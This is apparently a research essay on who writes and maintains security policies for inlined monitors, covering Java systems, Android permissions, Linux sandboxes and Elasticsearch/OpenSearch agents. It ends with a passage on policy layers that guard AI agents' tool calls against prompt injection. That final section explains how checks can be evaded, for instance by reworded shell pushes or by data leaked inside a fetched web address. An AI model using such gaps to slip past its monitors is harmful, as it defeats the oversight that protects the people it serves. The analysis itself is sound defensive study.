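The papers on inlined monitors explain how to write a policy in far more detail than who should write it. Someone had to write the first version, revise it when the program or platform changed, and handle complaints when it blocked something harmless. We don't know how many sites rejected a monitor because they had nobody to do this work, but we can look at whom the researchers had in mind and at other systems where somebody clearly had the job.

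### Five possible owners

| Possible owner | What they know | What they can do | What they gain | Who gets the blame when the policy blocks legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's developer | How the program works, but not what each site wants to protect | Change the code and ship a policy with it | Little, since customers can't easily tell a tight policy from a loose one | The developer, because the product looks broken |
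| The platform vendor | The platform's methods, but little about any one program | Enforce a rule everywhere by default | Fewer attacks on the platform | The vendor, especially after an update |
| The site's administrator | What the site needs to protect, but seldom how the program works inside | Decide what runs, and turn the monitor off | Fewer incidents to clean up | The administrator, from colleagues who can't work |
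| The end user | What they are trying to do at that moment | Approve or refuse on their own device | Protection for their own data | The program, or the users themselves |
| A third party, such as a security company | Many programs, mostly from the outside | Nothing, until a site installs its policy | Fees or reputation | The third party, from all its customers at once |

The person who knows why a program behaves as it does rarely has the authority to decide what it may do. Suppose a new version of a mail client connects to a server that the old policy doesn't allow. The developer knows why the client connects, and the administrator knows whether the company permits such connections. When the monitor blocks the connection, the user complains to the administrator, who can't tell a new feature from an attack without asking the developer.

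Whoever owns the policy also has a reason to loosen it, because nearly all the complaints are about rules that are too strict. This may help explain why, in the experience of Java's maintainers, most applications that turned on the Security Manager granted their code every permission.

### Polymer's security architects

Bauer and colleagues write of "security architects" and "security programmers", but these terms don't indicate who employs them. They might work for the company that uses the program, the company that sells it, or somebody else.

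Their policy for email clients also leaves some decisions to other people. Whoever controls the signing key decides which clients are exempt from most of the restrictions, and the user answers the confirmation prompts for the rest.

Another component, AutoUpdate, checks a remote site once a day for a new version of the policy and loads it into the running program. Bauer and colleagues wanted to be able to add restrictions as people discovered vulnerabilities, but they don't say who would run the site or write the updates. Whoever ran the site could replace the policy on every machine that used it, including machines with signed clients.

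The client's developer would be an odd choice, because the policy exists to restrain a client that the site does not trust. A large company could run the update site for its own staff if it employed someone who knew both Polymer and JavaMail. A security company seems the most plausible operator, because businesses already paid anti-virus vendors for regular updates and a vendor could have spread the work over many customers. But while every company wants viruses blocked, one may ban attachments that another uses routinely. The vendor would have had to sell a general policy and leave each customer to adjust it, and there is no sign that any company tried this.

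### Contracts for mobile phones

The European research project S3MS (Security of Software and Services for Mobile Systems) gave the program's developer a specific part of the work. Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues describe the security system on Java phones that the project hoped to improve. An application from a trusted signer could do anything, while for any other application the phone prompted the user to allow each security-relevant action.

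In the project's scheme, security-by-contract, the developer ships a contract that sets an upper limit on what the application will do. The phone holds a policy that limits what any application may do. Both are security automata, so the phone can check whether the policy permits every sequence of actions that the contract permits. If it does, the application runs unchanged. If it doesn't, or if there is no contract, the phone can instead inline a monitor that enforces the policy. The phone also needs evidence that the application obeys its contract, which can be a signature from a third party that has inspected the code or a mathematical proof that the phone checks.

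Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2010), in *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs*, describe a chess game in which each move takes either 20 bytes of network traffic or one text message. The game stops a player after 100 moves, so its contract sets limits of 2,000 bytes and 100 messages. (As printed, it lets through a 101st message.) The contract satisfies their sample phone policy, which allows 10,000 bytes and has no rule about text messages. The phone would therefore accept the game even if the phone's owner had to pay for every message. Whoever wrote the policy still had to think of text messages, however careful the game's developer had been.

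S3MS was less clear about who that person was. Desmet, Joosen and colleagues say in *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform* that the device's owner defines the policy. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the network operator and the user decide together what an application may do. Desmet and colleagues also argue that a user cannot know what a downloaded program does. An owner could still set a policy without that knowledge, such as keeping games off the network, but few phone owners would have written a security automaton to express it.

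The project showed a prototype to companies in December 2007. *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute*, a news article from February 2008, reports that France Telecom was finishing a study of commercial uses and that the project was registering "security-by-contract" as a trademark. There is no sign that any phone shipped with the system. Some of the researchers later adapted the idea to smart cards (Dragoni and Massacci, 2011, *Supporting software evolution for open smart cards by security-by-contract*) and then to networked household devices. *IoT Security Configurability with Security-by-Contract* (Giaretta, Dragoni and Massacci, 2019) proposes that manufacturers write the contracts and issue a new contract and proof with each software update. It still leaves open who would provide the policies, suggesting smart-home companies, consumer groups, security companies, non-profit organisations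 or the network's administrator.

### Asking the user

Android phones had a simpler arrangement. A developer listed the permissions an application needed, such as sending text messages, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Google did not review applications at the time, so users made the final decision.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested in 2011 whether users were in a position to decide. They surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through advertisements inside applications, and interviewed 25 people in the San Francisco area. They watched the interviewees install a coupon application on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 24 whose behaviour they could classify, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about them but did not look, and 10 had never noticed them. Four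 out of 24 is 17%, and with so few people the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. But 17.5% of the survey respondents also said they had looked at permissions during their last installation.

The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed an application to do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, only 8 (2.6%) got them all right. An answer counted as correct only if the person chose every right option and no wrong one, so this figure understates what users knew. About 53% of the answers included at least one right option. Felt and colleagues were themselves wrong about one of the questions, and learned only later that any Android application could view and edit the user's photos without permission.

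A fifth of the interviewees had used the system as Google intended and could describe in detail a time they cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews, which most users read.

Since 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions while an application is running, so the user can see what prompted the request. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 users for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of the requests (*Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*).

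*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 decisions on permission requests by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected, so they were not just tapping "allow" every time. They refused 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation but only 7.1% of those that came with one. But the application's developer writes the explanation and wants the user to say yes. Part of the gap may also come from how the study counted refusals. Some applications show the explanation in their own window before Android asks, and the study did not count people who refused there.

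Users still had trouble understanding what they were granting. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed people the requests and asked what each would let the application do. Only 6.1% worked out the full scope of the permissions they saw. For example, when Android asks whether an application may "make and manage phone calls", saying yes also lets the application read the phone's unique identifier.

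Most of the users in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) believed that granting a permission was their responsibility, and many of the developers agreed. Some of those developers had requested extra permissions because they were confused about what a permission covered or what a library needed.

Android's permissions spread widely anyway, because Google built them into every phone. But Android users have to judge only about a dozen broad groups of permissions, and if they find that difficult, they could hardly have maintained a list of Java methods.

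### Rules that arrive with the software

Browser makers write the rules for their own sandboxes. Chrome's developers wrote the process that draws web pages, so they know what access it needs. They ship the code and its restrictions in the same update, and they get the bug report if the two conflict. OpenSSH's developers could likewise correct their own system-call filter when it proved too strict.

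Linux distributions write and maintain policies for programs that other people wrote. Red Hat and Fedora ship policies for SELinux, a kernel mechanism that labels processes and files and enforces rules about which processes may use which files. Ubuntu ships profiles for AppArmor. A distribution chooses which version of each program to include, so it can test the rules against that version and send out corrections with its ordinary updates. This avoids much of the trouble that platform changes cause for sites that write their own policies.

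Linux distributions kept the work of writing and maintaining policy manageable by restricting fewer programs. Fedora began with a strict SELinux policy meant to cover the whole system, but in late 2004 it switched the default to a "targeted" policy, which confined a small set of network services and left most other programs unrestricted. For years, Ubuntu supplied an AppArmor profile for Firefox that was disabled by default. A profile that suits everybody is harder to write for a browser than for a time server, because people use a browser to open and save files wherever they like, while a time server does much the same thing on every machine.

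Administrators still have to handle whatever is different about their site. SELinux policies come with on-off settings for common cases, including one that lets a web server open network connections to other machines. An administrator who doesn't know about that setting may turn off enforcement altogether with one command. It is unclear how often this happens. The shipped profiles show that an organisation will maintain policies for other people's programs, but not that sites leave them switched on.

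Ownership of a policy can also be split. Android uses SELinux too, and phone makers alter its policy for their own devices. The goal of *SEPAL* (2021) was to analyse these changes on a large scale. Elasticsearch later divided the work between plugin developers, who requested permissions, and administrators, who approved them.

### Would a clear owner have made the policies affordable?

Unclear ownership is partly the same problem as the effort of writing policies, because a shared owner can save each site most of that effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy takes 200 hours to write and 1,000 sites want it. If each site writes its own, they spend 200,000 hours in total. If one organisation writes it and each site spends two hours adjusting it, the total is 2,200 hours. The policy still takes 200 hours to write, but a site that would never spend 200 hours might well spend two.

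However, a policy can fail even when it has a clear owner. A website's operator usually controls its pages, sets its Content Security Policy, hears the complaints and benefits if attacks fail. Yet most of the policies that tried to restrict scripts didn't work, often because the operators didn't know what else was on the domains they approved.

Bauer and colleagues had already written an email policy for Polymer. A company whose staff used a JavaMail client could have started from that policy, removed the features it didn't want, and avoided most of the initial work. Nobody is known to have done so. The company would still have needed someone to revise the policy for new versions of JavaMail and Java, and no one had offered to do that. This suggests that the lack of a maintainer mattered separately from the work of writing the first version, but the evidence is weak because the company would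 also have had to run Polymer's modified libraries.

Much of the email policy was general enough for a vendor to maintain and sell. But the most likely buyer was an administrator, who already controlled the company's mail server. Software on the server could log messages and remove dangerous attachments for every client without rewriting them. It couldn't stop a malicious client from reading private files or sending them out by another route, so Polymer's main selling point would have had to be protection against malicious clients.

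## What happened when Elasticsearch and OpenSearch inlined their checks?

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are Java programs that companies run on their own servers to search documents and logs. Both used the Security Manager to restrict plugins, then replaced it with a Java agent that inserts checks into bytecode. They are the best evidence that an inlined monitor can reach production even when people have to write policies for it. They aren't independent examples, though, because Amazon started OpenSearch in 2021 from a copy of Elasticsearch's code, which already depended on the Security Manager.

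### What OpenSearch had to replace

A plugin adds a feature to the search engine, such as a new way to store backups, and runs in the engine's JVM. In its account of the change, OpenSearch says it does not treat plugins as secure by default. Under the Security Manager, a plugin's developer listed the permissions it needed in a file called plugin-security.policy and wrapped each sensitive operation in doPrivileged. The administrator had to approve the list when installing the plugin. Developers often complained that they learned which operations needed permission only when the plugin failed.

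OpenSearch also guarded against code from outside, such as code sent in a request to the search engine. All installed code held a permission called SpecialPermission, and a plugin could check for it before doing anything privileged. The check failed if outside code was anywhere on the call stack, so an attacker could not use the plugin's permissions.

OpenSearch 3.0, released in 2025, came with Java 21, which still had the Security Manager. The developers stopped using it early, partly because Java was about to remove it and partly because keeping it would have prevented plugin developers from using virtual threads, which are lightweight threads that let a server handle many tasks at once. Virtual threads carry no permissions when the Security Manager is on.

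The search for a replacement began in December 2021. The developers considered five options:

- running plugins outside the search engine's process, which OpenSearch calls a radical change;
- switching from the standard JVM to GraalVM, another Java runtime;
- restricting the process with systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux distributions;
- writing a Java agent;
- removing the Security Manager and everything that depended on it.

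OpenSearch's developers chose systemd and an agent together because no single option did everything the Security Manager had done. The systemd rules limit the system calls OpenSearch can make and the directories it can write to, and they remove some of its Linux capabilities.

Like other operating-system sandboxes, systemd applies its rules to the whole process, so giving one plugin network access to upload backups gives it to every plugin. The OpenSearch project concluded that systemd could not replace per-plugin control. Also, systemd is unavailable on Windows and on Linux systems that start services another way.

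### How OpenSearch's agent checks a call

The JVM loads the agent at startup, before OpenSearch itself runs. The agent uses Byte Buddy, a library for editing bytecode, to insert checks into operations that open or connect sockets and those that create, read or write files. Simplified, a network operation then looks like this:

```
connect(address):
    origin = code responsible, found from the call stack    # inserted
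    if the policy doesn't let origin connect: refuse        # inserted
    ... the ordinary code ...
```

The policy is still the plugin's plugin-security.policy file, and administrators still approve it during installation. Developers therefore had little to relearn, and existing plugins already had policies.

The agent covers much less than the Security Manager did. OpenSearch's developers say that checking every kind of permission would have slowed the program significantly and required a lot of repetitive code, so they concentrated on files and the network, where they saw the highest risk. They published no measurements with this explanation, but it is plausible given the more than 1,000 methods that Java's developers had to maintain.

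OpenSearch leaves the remaining controls to systemd, which can only partly replace them. For example, the Security Manager could restrict reflection, but systemd cannot, because reflection happens inside the JVM and needs no system call.

### How Elasticsearch's entitlements work

Elastic, which develops Elasticsearch, calls the software's permissions "entitlements". According to Elastic's *Creating classic plugins*, each entitlement lets code call a defined set of methods in the JDK, the package that contains the JVM and Java's standard libraries. Code that calls one of these methods without the entitlement gets a NotEntitledException error. Elastic's *Entitlements* lists seven entitlements that plugins can request.

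| Entitlement | What it lets a plugin do |
|---|---|
| files | Read or write the paths that its policy lists |
| outbound_network | Connect to other machines |
| inbound_network | Accept connections from other machines (now deprecated) |
| set_https_connection_properties | Change settings on an encrypted web connection |
| manage_threads | Create threads or change their properties |
| load_native_libraries | Load machine code, which Java's rules do not restrain |
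| write_system_properties | Change listed settings that the whole JVM shares |

Elasticsearch adds the checks by loading an agent into its own JVM. In the Elastic forum thread *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup*, someone who appears to be the Elasticsearch developer David Turner explains that the agent patches the running JDK to add a check to each security-sensitive method. According to Elastic's reference pages for developers, the inserted code passes the monitor an identifier for the method, the class that called it, and the arguments.

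Java's standard method for finding the calling class fails when the call comes from outside Java, such as when native code calls a Java method. Elastic wrote its own version to handle that case.

From the class, the monitor works out which Java module the caller belongs to. (A module is a named group of packages.) It then consults the plugin's policy file, entitlement-policy.yaml. In the format that Elastic documents, the policy for a plugin that uploads backups through a client library might look like this:

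```
com.acme.backup:
  - manage_threads
com.acme.storageclient:
  - outbound_network
```

The plugin's own code is allowed to start threads, and the client library it uses is allowed to connect to other machines. With entitlements, permissions therefore don't spread to callers as they did under stack inspection.

The drawback is that plugin code without network access can still connect through a library that has it. Dividing rights within a plugin therefore helps mainly against a faulty or compromised library and does little to restrain the plugin's own code. Plugins that don't use modules lack even this division, because all their code shares one entry, ALL-UNNAMED.

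Elastic says it aims to limit the damage when an attacker manages to run code on the server. An administrator can undo much of that protection by approving load_native_libraries. Elastic warns that machine code can alter the JVM or get around the file and network checks. Anderson required a monitor to be tamper-proof, and an inlined monitor can't meet that requirement once the program may load arbitrary machine code.

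### Are these really inlined reference monitors?

Both agents fit the definition of an inlined reference monitor. A rewriter inserts checks into the code of Java's libraries, and these checks intercept security-relevant actions and can stop them. As with Polymer, complete mediation holds at most for the methods the vendor chose to instrument.

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch enforce a much narrower range of policies than the research systems could. A plugin's developer picks from a fixed list of permissions and can't define a new event, such as sending an email. The permissions also don't depend on what the plugin has already done. A plugin with both the files and outbound_network permissions can read a private file and then send it, which SASI's example policy prevented.

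The closest research system is PoET's inlined version of stack inspection. Sites had little reason to adopt it while Java had stack inspection built in. OpenSearch built an inlined version of much the same check when Java's own was about to be removed. This suggests that Java's built-in checks suppressed some demand for inlined ones, but probably not much. Mullan and Buckley list four other projects that had removed their support for the Security Manager (Derby, Ant, SpotBugs and Tomcat), and they don't mention any of them building a replacement.

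### Java's developers recommended rewriting

Unlike Elasticsearch's agent, the small agent that Mullan and Buckley published to block direct calls to System.exit edits the application's calls instead of the JDK. A program could therefore still call System.exit through reflection, or by passing the method to other code as `System::exit`, both of which a check inside System.exit would catch.

The agent edits bytecode with a library that is part of Java, so it should be less likely to reject classes compiled for a newer Java release.

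Oracle employees gave similar advice elsewhere. Inside Java (2024), a site run by Oracle's Java team, described agents that rewrite code as a more reliable way to intercept calls than the Security Manager. In *New candidate JEP*, on the mailing list for Java's developers, Bateman (2024) recommended an agent to Lothar Kimmeringer, who had used the Security Manager to control when his application could exit and start other programs. Kimmeringer objected that relying on the operating system to control other programs would destroy the application's platform independence, his reason for choosing Java twenty years earlier.

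Others thought the advice unrealistic. Mathieu (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, argued that many projects could not manage such low-level work and that later Java releases might break whatever they built. He also feared that the community would end up with tens of agents whose differences would create security holes. He wanted Java to keep a built-in mechanism at least for file access. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch partly support his prediction that agents would differ. They began with the same code and the same Security Manager, and now have two agents with different coverage and different rules about which code is responsible for a call.

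### How a missing entitlement broke logins

Elastic's first releases with entitlements contained a mistake in one of its own policies. Many companies keep user accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory, and Elasticsearch can check passwords against it using the LDAP protocol. *LDAP Connection Elastic*, a forum thread, includes a log of the problem at one site from 18 April 2025.

1. An administrator upgraded Elasticsearch to version 8.18.0. LDAP logins had worked in 8.17.
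2. Someone tried to log in. The component that handles logins, x-pack-core, called a third-party LDAP library made by UnboundID.
3. The library tried to open a network connection to the Active Directory server.
4. The inserted check identified the caller as the module unboundid.ldapsdk, inside x-pack-core, and looked for outbound_network in the policy that Elastic had written for that component. The entitlement was missing, so the check raised NotEntitledException.
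5. The library treated the exception as an ordinary connection failure and reported error 91, "connect error". Elasticsearch then rejected the login.

The administrator tested the LDAP server with a separate program, ldapsearch, which connected normally because it ran outside the monitored JVM. That result could easily have led someone to look for a fault in Elasticsearch's LDAP settings. But the log did contain the name of the missing entitlement, in the middle of a long error message.

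Elastic acknowledged in its list of known issues that the policy was too restrictive, and published a workaround. Administrators could add a startup option containing a replacement policy in encoded form. Decoded, it reads:

```
versions:
  - 8.18.0
  - 9.0.0
policy:
  unboundid.ldapsdk:
    - set_https_connection_properties
    - outbound_network
```

Elastic fixed the fault permanently in version 8.18.2 by adding outbound_network to the policy that came with Elasticsearch. A user in the forum thread reported that 9.0.1 still had the fault, and another recommended 9.0.2. The workaround includes only versions 8.18.0 and 9.0.0, so anyone who moved to 9.0.1 would probably have had to edit the workaround.

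Elastic's developers wrote the application, the monitor and the policy, and had only a few permissions to choose from, but they still left out one as basic as network access for a login library. In 2021, an upgrade to Elasticsearch 7.11.0 had already broken LDAP because the same library lacked permissions under the Security Manager. The new enforcement mechanism did not make it easier to know which permissions a third-party library needs.

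Elasticsearch grants no network access by default, so the omission caused failed logins and users complained. A mistake that granted too much access would be harder to notice. Version 8.18.2 also changed entitlements to check hidden frames, which are call stack entries that Java normally leaves out of stack traces. The release note is a single line, so it isn't clear whether the old behaviour had let any code escape a check.

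### Other failures in Elastic's own software

Version 8.18.2 also added a missing entitlement to the plugin that stores backups on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two more faults show that a policy can be wrong even when no entry is missing.

Windows ignores capitalization in file names, but Elasticsearch's entitlement checks did not. If an administrator had installed Elasticsearch in `C:\ELK` and started it from `c:\elk`, the monitor treated these as different directories and blocked Elasticsearch from reading its own files. Elastic fixed this in 8.18.1. If a policy had listed forbidden paths instead of permitted ones, the same error would have let a program open forbidden files.

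The other fault appeared in versions 9.2.8 and 9.3.3 and affected backups to Google's cloud storage. Google's library looks for credentials in a file and, if it can't find them there, requests them from a server inside Google's cloud. The library used to move on to the server when the monitor refused access to the file, because NotEntitledException was a kind of AccessControlException, an error from the Security Manager's era that the library handled. Elastic changed NotEntitledException so that it was no longer a kind of AccessControlException. The policy stayed the same, but the library now stopped at the refusal and never contacted the server.

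Elastic fixed both versions in the next release. Until then, administrators could use a policy patch that let the library read the file's directory.

### Tools and plugins that the checks blocked

Outside developers had more trouble, because they could not correct Elastic's monitor. In *How to Configure Trust/Entitlements for Datadog APM Java Agent on Elasticsearch 9.X*, flyxp11 wanted to load a commercial performance-monitoring agent to trace requests through Elasticsearch, but the monitor denied the agent the outbound_network entitlement. Datadog, the agent's maker, then said that it had not certified the agent with entitlements, and flyxp11 decided to trace only the client applications. Elastic already advised against third-party agents in its documentation, saying they can crash Elasticsearch or corrupt data. It is also hard to call the refusal a mistake, since an unknown agent that sends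 data to another machine looks much like what the monitor is meant to stop.

A user of Arthas, a tool for diagnosing live Java programs, reported a similar refusal in *ES 8.19.5 encountered a NotEntitledException when attach to the ES process*. The user had written a policy for Arthas, but it didn't follow the format in Elastic's documentation. The startup option also pointed to a file, whereas Elastic's own workarounds put the encoded policy in the option itself. The policy might not have worked even in the right format, because the monitor listed the tool's component as unknown.

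Some plugins can't run without a redesign. In *I have a custom search plugin that I can install*, eereiter had a plugin that used Clojure, a programming language that runs on the JVM. Clojure creates classes while a program runs and needs its own class loader for them. Elastic does not offer outside plugins the entitlement to create one, because code that can load arbitrary classes could compromise the server. Someone replied that entitlements could not be switched off and that the only option was to rework the plugin. SASI's policies had to forbid loading new code for much the same reason.

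*Stable analysis plugin with native library fails entitlements in Elasticsearch 8.19.12* describes a plugin that failed even though its developer had apparently followed the documentation. The plugin's policy requested load_native_libraries, and Elasticsearch displayed the request as a warning.

These reports show that entitlements moved some of the work of writing policies to plugin developers, and that a few developers got stuck. They don't show how many plugins broke, because they come from people who asked for help in public.

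### Obstacles that one vendor could remove

Elastic had several advantages over a university group with a rewriter. It controls both the application and the monitor, so a customer gets them in one download and doesn't have to rewrite anything. When a policy is wrong, the complaint goes to the people who can fix it. A plugin's developer requests entitlements and the administrator approves them, so each has a definite job, although some administrators probably approve the list without reading it.

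The list of permissions is also short, with seven entitlements for a plugin developer to choose from. Elastic decides which JDK methods belong to each. It does this work once for all its customers, but has to repeat some of it as Java changes. In *8.18 entitlement-search jar compatible with jre 17*, a user who inspected the files of version 8.18 reported separate classes for Java 19 through 23. These included an entitlement checker for Java 20, which suggests that Elastic adjusts its checks for individual Java releases.

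Elastic reduces the risk of platform changes by shipping a JDK with Elasticsearch, so its developers can find out what has changed before their customers do. Polymer left each site to find such changes itself. Elastic's release notes record each move to a new JDK build, most recently of Java 27. Elastic also requires plugin developers to rebuild each classic plugin for every Elasticsearch release, and Elasticsearch won't start with a plugin built for a different one. This is a nuisance for developers, but it prevents an old plugin from running unnoticed against new checks.

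OpenSearch shared the most important of these advantages. It comes with its own JDK, its developers maintain the agent, and its list of operations is even shorter. Before they wrote their agents, both projects already had plugins, administrators and a habit of writing policy files. A company starting from nothing would have had to create these, so the projects' success is weaker evidence about whether an ordinary Java application could adopt an inlined monitor.

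Even a vendor with this much control depends on how Java loads agents. Because Java now discourages loading them into a running program, JVM Advent (2024) advises developers to load them at startup. OpenSearch does so. Elasticsearch starts first and then attaches the agent to itself, and at one site this step failed. According to *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup*, version 8.19.4 would not start when its log directory was on a network drive with unusual ownership settings, though 8.18 had run there. The user reproduced the fault and avoided it by using a different kind of drive. After more than two weeks of discussion, nobody had explained why the log directory would affect the agent.

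## Are complete policies easier to write for an AI agent's tools?

An AI agent (unrelated to the Java agents described earlier) is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending an email. A complete policy is easier to write for an agent with a few well-defined tools than for a Java program, but most of the difficulty returns if the agent can also run shell commands. Changes to tools cause much the same trouble as changes to libraries did, and are worse in one respect, because an agent can start using a new tool before anyone has examined it.

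### How a policy layer checks a tool call

To send an email, an agent's model produces a tool call, which contains a function's name and arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads before choosing its next step. An agent policy layer sits between the model and the function and checks each call against a policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks a person to decide. If it refuses, the model typically receives an error message instead of the result.

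The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them. A policy layer checks only the resulting tool call, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such layer. Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

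Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a system called FORGE in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They cite Erlingsson and Schneider and say that FORGE inlines its monitor in a similar way, but at the points where an agent calls its tools. FORGE wraps the functions that run tool calls in several agent frameworks, along with the methods that send requests in two Python web libraries. Its complete mediation therefore depends on a list of methods, as Polymer's did, and code that writes directly to a network socket escapes the check. But the list is short, and one person can write it for everyone who uses the same framework.

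### One policy for seven tools

A policy much like Erlingsson and Schneider's file-and-network example could forbid an agent from sending anything outside the company after it reads a confidential file. The agent might have seven tools for email, the web, code repositories and the shell.

| Tool | Can it read a confidential file? | Can it send data outside? |
|---|---|---|
| read_email(id) | Yes, as an attachment | No |
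| send_email(to, body) | No | Yes, if any recipient is outside the company |
| fetch_page(address) | No | Yes, inside the address |
| read_file(repository, path) | Yes | No |
| open_issue(repository, text) | No | Yes, if the repository is public |
| push_branch(repository, branch) | No | Yes, if the repository is public |
| run_command(text) | Depends on the command | Depends on the command |

Without the shell, the policy fits in a few lines:

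```
before each call:
    if call can send data outside and seen_confidential: refuse
    if call reads a confidential file: seen_confidential = true
```

The policy author has only six tools to classify. At the 99% success rate per item assumed earlier, the author would classify all six correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 13% for 200 Java methods. Tool arguments also have names and types, so a rule can test the recipient of an email directly, without a list of mail methods like Polymer's.

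Even with this list, it is easy to miss that fetching a web page can send data out, because it looks like reading. An agent can put a file's contents in the address it requests, and whoever runs the website can then read them. Palumbo and colleagues included a special test for this in one of their policies. Somebody must also label the confidential files, because no policy language does that.

FORGE expresses such rules in Datalog, a language from database research in which a conclusion holds when all the listed conditions hold. Dropping one condition from Palumbo and colleagues' main example gives the policy above:

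```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first two lines mark an event as carrying a secret if it is a confidential input or depends on another marked event. The third line blocks any external message with that mark. FORGE records the dependencies in a graph as the agent runs. The graph is useful when several agents work together, since one may have read the file while another has not. It makes little difference within a single agent's conversation. Nobody can tell which earlier text influenced a model's decision, so FORGE treats each message from the model as depending on everything in the model's context at the time.

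Like the 1999 original, the policy therefore blocks harmless messages too. Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this kind of strictness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of results, which is itself a simple defence.

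| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted content, and no confidential data to unauthorised recipients | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Check where each argument came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The third policy lets an agent write to an address that the user typed, even after the agent has read an untrusted web page. It nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, but it needed separate rules for destinations, kinds of action, individual targets and web addresses. Writing policies therefore still takes effort, because a short policy can be complete yet block much of the agent's work.

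### What a shell does to the list

The shell tool takes a single argument, a string that can start any program on the machine. One command can read a confidential file and send it to an outside server. Because this is only one tool call, a rule about what may happen after a read never applies. A cautious policy author could treat every command as both a possible read and a possible send, but the policy would then stop the agent at its second command.

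The alternative is to inspect the text of the command, which again requires listing everything that matters. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) includes rules for an agent that runs Python code. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check, and an action such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The rules are short, but most of the work of writing one goes into its conditions, which are ordinary Python functions. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by looking in the agent's code for a call that runs the shell command `rm`. Python has several other ways to delete a file, and a program can assemble the command from pieces as it runs.

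FORGE has the same weakness in a test with the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The policy required security scans of every edit before the agent could push code to a shared repository, and it recognised a push by looking for the text `git push` in the shell command. The command `git -C project push` also pushes code but doesn't contain that text, and a command that runs a script with the push inside it needn't contain it either. Palumbo and colleagues' claim that prompt injection cannot bypass these checks, because they don't depend on the meaning of the code, therefore seems too strong. They do say that anyone who moves the policy to another assistant must list that assistant's tools for editing and pushing.

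A site could instead permit only a few exact commands, but developers usually give an agent a shell so that it can do things they haven't listed.

### How large the policies were, and who wrote them

In each of these studies, the researchers wrote the hand-written policies themselves. Palumbo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues don't report how long this took. Neither do Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) in *Reason Less, Verify More*, which uses a much simpler method than FORGE. They wrote "gates", small Python functions that take a proposed call and the current database and either allow the call or reject it with a reason.

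| System | Policy language | Hand-written policy | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | Datalog | Several dozen rules for each of two businesses | τ²-Bench customer service | Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% (airline) and from 86.3% to 87.4% (shop) |
| Gates, Reddy and colleagues | Python functions | Four gates | τ²-Bench airline tasks | Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% |
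| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | Event, conditions, action | 25 rules for a coding agent | 750 requests to run risky code | Caught over 90% of the risky programs |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | Rules on tool names and arguments | General rules only; a model wrote the rest | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% |

Success on τ²-Bench rose when a gate blocked changes that the policy forbids, which is surprising because security checks usually make a program less useful or have no effect on its usefulness. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers under a long written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the agent then fails the task because the database ends up wrong. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of their agent's failures were of this kind, with no error message from any tool.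 Blocking the forbidden change gave the agent a chance to handle the request correctly.

The shop's tools already reject many forbidden requests. On eight of the shop's tasks, Reddy and colleagues measured a success rate of 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate block corrected requests.

A few rules may provide most of the benefit. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.2, FORGE's several dozen rules raised success from 63.0% to 77.5%, and Reddy and colleagues' four gates raised it from 61.2% to 71.6%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different simulated customers, and the gain from the gates could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 percentage points. Both groups found that the rule on eligibility for cancellation mattered most. It accounted for 42 of the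 93 airline calls that FORGE blocked. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, it was the only gate whose removal lowered success, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. But 40 of the 42 refusals from their gate for baggage charges, a function of a few lines, blocked calls that the benchmark's own solution makes.

These studies are better evidence that people can write useful policies than that they can write complete ones. The airline and the shop came with hundreds of lines of written rules, so the researchers didn't have to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. Those decisions were a large part of the work for Polymer's email policy. A benchmark score can also hide omissions from a policy. Both businesses forbid the agent to make more than one tool call at a time, but FORGE's policies left this rule out. With FORGE running, 34% of the airline agents' turns with tool calls broke it.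 In the shop trials without FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues found 17 in which the agent looked up products before confirming who the customer was, and 13 of those received full marks.

AgentSpec's result calls for similar caution because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks that the benchmark tests. Some rules were also too broad. The coding rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection.

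### Policies that language models write

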